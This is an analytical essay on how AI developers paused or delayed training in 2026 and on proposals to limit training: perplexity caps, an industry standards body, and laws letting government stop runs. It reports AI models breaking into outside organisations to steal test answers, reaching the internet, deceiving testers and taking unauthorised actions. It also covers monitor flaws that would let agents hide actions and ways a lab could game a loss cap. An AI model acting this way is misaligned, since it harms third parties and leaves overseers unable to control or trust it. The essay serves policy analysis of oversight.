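The July break-in at Hugging Face involved two OpenAI models that were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Fortune (2026) reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. The unreleased model was the main driver of the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI responded with strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and regularly briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee on them.

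Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Fortune reported in September that both companies had named their RL environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic said it had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's.

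According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model to meet a higher standard of safety and security. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet the standards it thought necessary for more capable systems, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported. That postponement was partly meant to improve detection of misuse. Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of another model to allow more testing and stronger monitoring, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

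| Decision-maker and step | When and how long | Trigger | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** pauses internal access to a long-running model | Before 20 July | Failures that its tests had missed | New tests | OpenAI |
| **OpenAI** shuts down a service used for training | From 20 July | Agents had compromised its research infrastructure | Some training resumed under tighter controls | Help Net Security |
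| **OpenAI** stops Astra work that falls short of new security requirements | From 7 August | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Work resumes as it meets the requirements, safety research first | OpenAI |
| **OpenAI** pauses RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra | RL resumed with more monitoring | OpenAI |
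| **OpenAI** holds its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same, plus a wish for more evidence of alignment | The run went ahead | OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* |
| **Anthropic** halts external cyber evaluations and pauses higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments, disclosed 31 August | Came after its models' three break-ins | A new monitoring tool | Anthropic; Fortune |
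| **OpenAI** pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model in training gained limited internet access | RL and internal use resumed; OpenAI abandoned the model involved | The Tribune |
| **OpenAI** shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September, for good | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base | thezvi |
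| **Anthropic** delays pretraining its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | No incident; a higher safety and security standard | Smaller research projects continue | Mathur |

The Tribune's figure of 11 days seems to count from 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI said it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter.

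### How far this record supports the companies

The companies stopped repeatedly without being forced to, and a company that cared only about its next release would have looked for something cheaper. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI will also keep paying for the new monitoring for as long as it stays in place.

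Some of these decisions also went further than any published rule required. After the September incident, OpenAI abandoned the model involved even though the training process had already correctly penalised its behaviour, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Anthropic's pretraining delay is stronger evidence because the company acted before anything went wrong. How much Anthropic gave up is less clear. Mathur reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Diario TI reports that he conceded the delay is small compared with the race. Anthropic had also announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier, so most of the commercial cost will come later, if it comes at all.

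A less flattering reading is that companies usually stopped after a model had done something harmful. OpenAI's July shutdown followed a break-in at another company, and Anthropic's summer pauses followed three such break-ins. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those organisations had no say in whether training went ahead.

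The claim that developers know their models best also looks weaker after 2026. According to an Axios headline, OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so it had relevant knowledge but did not act on it in time. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Insiders probably know the most about a model, but they may know less about the mistakes in their own systems, because people are bad at checking their own work.

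OpenAI was also slow to stop the training run affected by the September incident. The run should have stopped automatically when the incident set off an alert, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In the safety case for its training, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

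A regulator could not have stopped that run faster, but the argument from speed applies only to emergencies. Deciding whether to restart a run or begin a larger one takes days or weeks even inside a company, and OpenAI spent about three weeks in August deciding about its largest run. A company could keep the power to stop a run immediately while someone else decided whether to let it continue. Similarly, insiders' knowledge is a good reason for them to supply the evidence, but a weaker reason for them to be its only judges.

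Companies have also judged differently. In August, Altman explained OpenAI's slowdown by citing its promise to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios described this as a public divergence between the two leading labs. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differ, but outsiders had no common standard for checking either claim.

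It is not obvious that OpenAI followed its own rule. Safety experts told Fortune in July that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in may have crossed into the Critical category, for which the Preparedness Framework was supposed to require a temporary halt to development. On 7 August, about two weeks after that report, OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. The Next Web, citing Axios, noted that Astra took no part in the break-in. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons to rate the earlier models lower. But it wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, so people have to trust its judgement, which is a lot to ask after a break-in.

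### Exceptions for competitors

The main objection to company judgement is that companies may become less cautious when caution is very expensive. They can change their commitments, and both leading developers' commitments include provisions about competitors.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

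The reasoning behind such an exception is presumably that if a careful company stops while a close rival carries on, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, and the careful company loses its influence over how the industry develops. According to Diario TI, Amodei argues along these lines in his November essay, where he rejects a complete halt to development as neither viable nor desirable because authoritarian states must not develop the technology first.

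OpenAI's exception is older and narrower. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Greek news site Liberal.gr, drawing on TechCrunch, listed four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level (presumably more protective than the rival's).

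OpenAI's reason is marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to that from models already available. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than they otherwise would. This argument is fair for misuse but much weaker for the risks of training, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to break out of a test environment.

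Critics can accept all this and still object. A promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, which is when a rival is close behind. An exception for close rivals therefore removes the promise in the situation people most wanted it to cover. It also gives the least careful developer influence over everyone else's safeguards. OpenAI's last condition slows the decline in safeguards, since the company must stay more protective than its rival and can't simply copy the rival's standards, but OpenAI itself decides whether each of the four conditions holds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on the day of the update that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because its list of changes didn't mention that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

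In 2026 the two companies were mostly more cautious than these clauses required. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear lead at the high end. Anthropic delayed pretraining when American rivals were within months of it, although its policy no longer obliged it to pause without a significant lead. These decisions count against the prediction that competitive pressure always overrides caution.

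But none of this binds either company next time. Amodei presents Anthropic's November measures, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, as experiments and not permanent commitments. He says the company will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so Anthropic itself decides how much progress is enough. In the same essay, he argues that self-regulation is insufficient for the industry as a whole, because a single company that failed to comply could put the public in danger.

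## The case for limits agreed among developers

If the leading developers all promised to stop at the same point, OpenAI and Anthropic would need the exceptions for competitors in their policies much less. This is the main argument for an agreement among developers, and OpenAI made it twice in November 2026.

Jakub Pachocki was the first to propose common limits, in a post that OpenAI published on 22 November. The industry would agree on a first limit and on what developers must achieve before passing it, and further limits would follow. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the automated systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He would base the limit on perplexity "and other measurements" but doesn't say what the others are.

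Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with a broader statement of OpenAI's position. They want limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) gets ahead of humans. These limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on monitorability (how reliably overseers can detect unsafe behaviour), since models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

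Altman and Brockman acknowledge that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position.

Neither post proposes a numerical limit, a starting date, a judge or a penalty for breaking the limit. Of the five elements of a usable criterion, the trigger has only a unit, and the evidence has a subject (monitorability) but no test or pass mark. OpenAI may have left these points open because rivals would be unlikely to sign a standard that one company had already written, but so far its proposal is closer to a call for negotiations than to a rule.

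### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. To test it, engineers take text that the model did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

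Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the same information on a different scale:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes L as "log-perplexity" but doesn't state the base of its logarithms. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, which are standard in machine learning. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* uses 2 instead of e in the formula, which gives the same perplexity if the loss is also in base 2. If OpenAI's figures were in base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99, not 2.69.

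| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| **The model that began solving open mathematics problems** | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
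| **Future models** | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | New "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

The differences look tiny for such a large change in ability. One plausible explanation is that most tokens are easy and even old models predict them well. The remaining errors are on hard tokens, such as the next step of a calculation, which a model can predict only if it can do the calculation.

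### Why a pretraining measure might work as a trigger

A limit on loss could cover the start of a new pretraining run, which OpenAI's September guidelines and November reviews leave out. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, helped show in 2020 that loss falls predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. A developer can therefore estimate roughly what loss a run will reach before paying for it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

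Unlike a capability threshold, a loss limit would also apply to dangers that nobody has defined. Pachocki says OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 window. Loss also stays useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. The benchmarks in use when GPT-3 came out were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, but OpenAI can still use loss to compare GPT-3.5 with its newest models.

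Compute thresholds share some of these advantages, but they miss improvements in efficiency. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A compute trigger at that level would have missed most of them. Loss falls when a developer finds better methods as well as when it buys more chips, even if an AI system finds those methods. The role of AI matters to Pachocki, who thinks it could produce a rush of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

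The published figures also suggest that developers have little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the newer rate, a developer whose best model has a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

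The steeper line rests on less than a year of releases, so such extrapolations are unreliable. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such an error would distort the comparison between those two models but wouldn't by itself explain a steep fall two years later.

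Deciding where to put the limit is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki concedes that this was not clear in advance. thezvi adds that mathematics improved as loss fell, but that this does not prove the lower loss caused the improvement, since everything about the models was improving at once. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be fairly arbitrary. That might be acceptable, just as a speed limit of 50 is, although nothing special happens at 51, but the developers would have to agree on a number without evidence that danger begins there.

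### Comparing one developer with another

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity. The first is that developers are hard to compare, because each uses its own test data and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a tokenizer produces shorter tokens, each token is easier to predict and the loss per token falls, though the model is no better. Davidmanheim objected on the day of the proposal that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models appear significantly closer to any fixed limit.

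An example with invented numbers shows how far wrong this can go. Suppose two developers test their models on the same passage of 1,000 bytes (in English text or code, a byte is roughly a character). Developer A's tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. Developer B's tokenizer makes 320 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.66. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the total loss on the passage, and dividing by 1,000 gives the loss per byte:

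A: 250 × 0.80 = 200, or 0.200 per byte

B: 320 × 0.66 = 211.2, or 0.211 per byte

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, B would have to stop and A could continue, even though B's model predicts the passage slightly worse. Dividing the loss per byte by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits per byte, which gives 0.289 for A and 0.305 for B. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, has suggested that the industry might need this unit.

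Bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer but not that of the test data. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal codebase, because those are the numbers it relies on most. Outsiders can't repeat the test or tell how much OpenAI's models benefit from having been trained on similar code, which a rival's model would not have been. The exception is Microsoft, which ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set with OpenAI's permission and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two scores are directly comparable, but Suleyman called its access to the data a special case.

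Pachocki answers that developers will find transferable comparisons once they commit to transparency. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Mowshowitz accepts that scores may not be comparable at first, because he mainly wants to see how each company's own models change. Such scores are enough for tracking progress, but a limit that applies to every developer needs a shared scale from the start.

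### Progress that pretraining loss misses

The most damaging weakness is that loss measures only the first phase of training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable, and writing out its reasoning helps it solve much harder problems, but neither lowers the base model's loss. According to IT之家, Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number (higher is better).

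| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have caught GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anyone tracking only loss would have seen little change between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which Mowshowitz notes came almost three years later.

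Pachocki accepts this point, which is presumably why both OpenAI posts would combine perplexity with other measurements. But the result would then depend heavily on those other measurements.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss alone. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a substantial achievement for a single rule. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for those companies, particularly if the cap left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

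Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining alone could push companies to put more effort into RL, which risks reward hacking. This is a serious objection, since OpenAI and Anthropic both named their RL environments as a source of the trouble in the summer of 2026. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training could already turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could most likely build even smarter ones despite the cap. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete but still worth adopting.

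Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers for the related point that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model that becomes more confident about tokens it already predicted correctly will lower its loss without getting anything new right. Pachocki replies that perplexity is worth following because progress on it leads to entirely new abilities. This is a decent answer for a trigger, which only has to mark when developers should stop and look.

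The last weakness Pachocki identifies is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach. The floor is above 0 because some of what people write is unpredictable. A model's loss is this floor, called the entropy of the text, plus its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.50, a model that improves from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.65, the same improvement removes 55%. He expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger leaps between checks.

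### Gaming and unused progress

Companies normally want good test results, but under a cap on loss, a company that wanted to keep training would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. The model could therefore be very capable without coming near the limit.

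Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler versions probably exist. A company might change its tokenizer, train the model to predict several tokens at once, or include data that worsens its predictions in a way that is hard to undo. Some of these changes could have honest purposes. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company hid. They still think a loss limit is harder to game than a requirement to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

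Their other main worry is overhang, which is progress that a company has made but not yet used. A cap stops a company from training a better model, but its researchers can keep finding better ways to train one. If the company later exceeds the cap, or the developers relax it, the company could apply these discoveries at once and make up much of the progress it had missed. Theft or a leak could also give the discoveries to someone who never agreed to the cap.

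Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every method of slowing AI down creates some overhang, and that a delay is harmful overall only if the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good. They would favour the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Such a restriction would deal with the overhang, but it would mean policing much smaller experiments, which are harder to detect than a frontier training run.

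### Whether other developers have accepted the proposal

As of early December 2026, OpenAI has not announced a perplexity limit for itself, and no other developer appears to have agreed to one. OpenAI could have offered to stop training at a stated loss if others did the same.

Several critics of the industry liked the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Mowshowitz, whose post collects these reactions, agreed that perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores.

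Microsoft came closest to joining. Suleyman said the company fully supported OpenAI's transparency initiative and would share its progress on a common test set, but he did not say that Microsoft would stop at any particular score.

Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to stay silent until at least 14 December because it had just sold shares to the public and securities law restricted what it could say, but Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's article and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as a basis for a limit. According to IT之家, instead of a single loss threshold he would use capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop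 its successor.

The disagreement is more about the measure than the aim. Kaplan's choice fixes the problem with o3, since scores taken after RL would have caught it, but it gives up some of what Pachocki wanted because those scores come only after training. It would be sensible to use both an estimate of loss before the run and capability scores after it. Google does not appear to have published its figures or taken a public position on the limit.

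### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Someone would have to keep the shared test set, check the scores and decide whether a developer had met the condition for going further. An obvious candidate is an industry standards body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

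Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account of the plan. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, set qualifications for independent auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents, and define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members want it to because they think the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does such testing, lacks the resources to do it thoroughly.

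None of these tasks includes setting a limit on training. The closest task is defining how voluntary commitments work, which could cover a perplexity limit if the companies committed to one.

SAFA's independence is also uncertain, because the companies it would oversee are drawing up the shortlist of candidates. These include former officials from both parties, with Condoleezza Rice under consideration as chair, and two respected safety researchers, Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, as scientific advisers. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

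Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA and approves its rules. The three AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. Asianet Newsable reports that the White House told them to find industry consensus before the government became involved, and that the partnership then stalled. Without government involvement, a developer could presumably refuse to join SAFA, or leave when a rule became inconvenient.

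### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to hold back their products may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these as illegal outright, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by their effect on competition. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain level resembles a limit on output. No court appears to have ruled on one like this, so it is unclear how a judge would classify it.

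A safety motive would not by itself make an agreement among developers legal under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who said that a race between them was dangerous would be making a fairly similar argument.

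Authorities have also acted against agreements to slow down a technology. The American government sued the country's largest carmakers in 1969 for jointly delaying pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements harmed the public, whereas a safety limit agreed among AI developers would be meant to protect it, but the developers would have to persuade a court of the difference.

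Rivals in many industries write safety standards together, which is usually lawful if the process is open, the standard has a technical basis and nobody uses it to exclude competitors. On these grounds, SAFA's planned work on auditing and incident reports seems fairly safe legally, but a shared ceiling on capability is much riskier. FINRA has some protection from competition suits because Congress put the SEC in charge of supervising it. SAFA would not have that protection without government oversight.

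Competition law punishes agreements between companies but does not forbid them from independently making the same decision. This may explain why Kaplan describes Pachocki as suggesting that labs could "individually" adopt common limits. Publishing loss curves also carries less legal risk than exchanging them in private. But a company that sets its own limit can drop it without consulting anyone, and its rivals know this. The legally safest form of the proposal therefore does the least to reduce the competitive pressure that an agreement is supposed to remove.

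The companies could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge an agreement, but a favourable answer would not stop a private plaintiff from suing for triple damages. They would have firm protection only if Congress passed an exemption or a public authority set the limit itself.

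## The case for a public authority that can stop training

A legal limit would avoid the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying a statute rather than agreeing with one another to hold back. It would also bind developers that refused to join an industry agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed such a law on 30 November 2026, the day Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's position. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his proposal is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, although many of the critics it quotes think it is too weak.

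### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". The law would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It would have five parts:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it, use it internally or release it, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
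- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and audit developers. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without meeting matching safety and security standards.

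Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He would also leave liability law as it is, so a company that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with him on both points, and also agrees that liability alone is not enough.

### Risk assessments before training

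Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for models on sale. Under the new proposal, a developer would also need an assessment before it started training a new frontier model and before its own staff started using the model. The developer would show sensitive material to independent evaluators or regulators but might not have to publish it, according to an outline in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile opinion piece.

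The events of 2026 support this change. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased, and so was the one that reached the internet in September. An assessment before training would also cover the start of pretraining, which OpenAI's own reviews do not.

No model exists at that point, so part of the assessment would be a forecast of what it will be able to do. But an inspector could check other things immediately, such as how well the company isolates its training systems and whether its monitors work. These checks would be useful even if the forecast were poor, since METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company had missed.

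thezvi's worry is that a company could satisfy the requirement on paper. The post says that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with Californian law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy for its real decisions, and doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. This seems right about reports that a company merely has to file. A report matters more if somebody can reject it and stop the run.

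### Two grounds for stopping a run

Amodei would let the government stop training on two grounds. One is a finding of danger. Official or licensed testers would look for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also test the company's protections for its secret methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by attacking them. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block training, internal use or release, as long as it followed a defined administrative process.

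The other ground for blocking a model is that it has passed a capability threshold and its developer has no equivalent safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Regulators would not have to show that the model was likely to do harm. This matters because a dangerous model might behave well in tests. If the government had to prove danger, the developer would get the benefit of the doubt whenever the tests were inconclusive, whereas a required standard makes the developer prove that it has complied.

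This second power has nearly all the elements of a usable criterion. The threshold determines when it applies, the standard determines what evidence the developer needs, a public authority judges that evidence, and training stops if it falls short. But Amodei gives no values for the thresholds or the standards. Congress could write them into the law, but would more plausibly leave them to the agency that enforces it. Until somebody chooses them, nobody can say how strict the law would be. It might never stop a training run if the thresholds are high, but it would amount to a ban on stronger models if the thresholds are low and the standards very demanding.

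### How this goes beyond Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic (2026) had published a milder plan, its Advanced AI Framework, five months earlier. That plan covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, engage at least one independent evaluator, and report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them.

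Anthropic was less sure about enforcement and listed options. In one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models, or restrictions on models already in use, but none of these would stop a training run.

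| | June framework | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers above the compute limit and one of the two financial limits | Developers at or near the frontier |
| **When the developer reports on risk** | Every six months and at major releases | Before training, internal use and release |
| **Who checks** | An independent evaluator, perhaps a government agency later | A government agency or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
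| **What the government could stop** | Deployment | Training, internal use and release |
| **Grounds for stopping** | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A finding of unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safeguards |

In an essay published with the June framework, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example of a regulator. Under his proposal, models would go through technical tests as aircraft do, and the government could block or reverse a release. The comparison suits a release better than a training run, because an aircraft's design hurts nobody until someone flies the aircraft.

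Drug regulation is closer to what he proposed in November. An American company has to send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 30 days before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold before or after it starts. The FDA regulates trials because a drug can already do harm at that stage, as a model in training can.

In June, Amodei warned against getting ahead of the evidence, but thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. By September he had changed his mind about the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since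 about the summer.

In *Free to Build*, aicentral (2026) found that American proposals from early June regulated how people use AI and left its development to the builders. A bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. An executive order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. Officials had reportedly dropped an earlier version with 90-day reviews after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. A federal power to stop training would therefore be a much larger change than an extra round of tests before release.

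### How one model would pass through the process

Suppose a company wants to train a successor to its best model. The dates, thresholds and standards in this example are invented.

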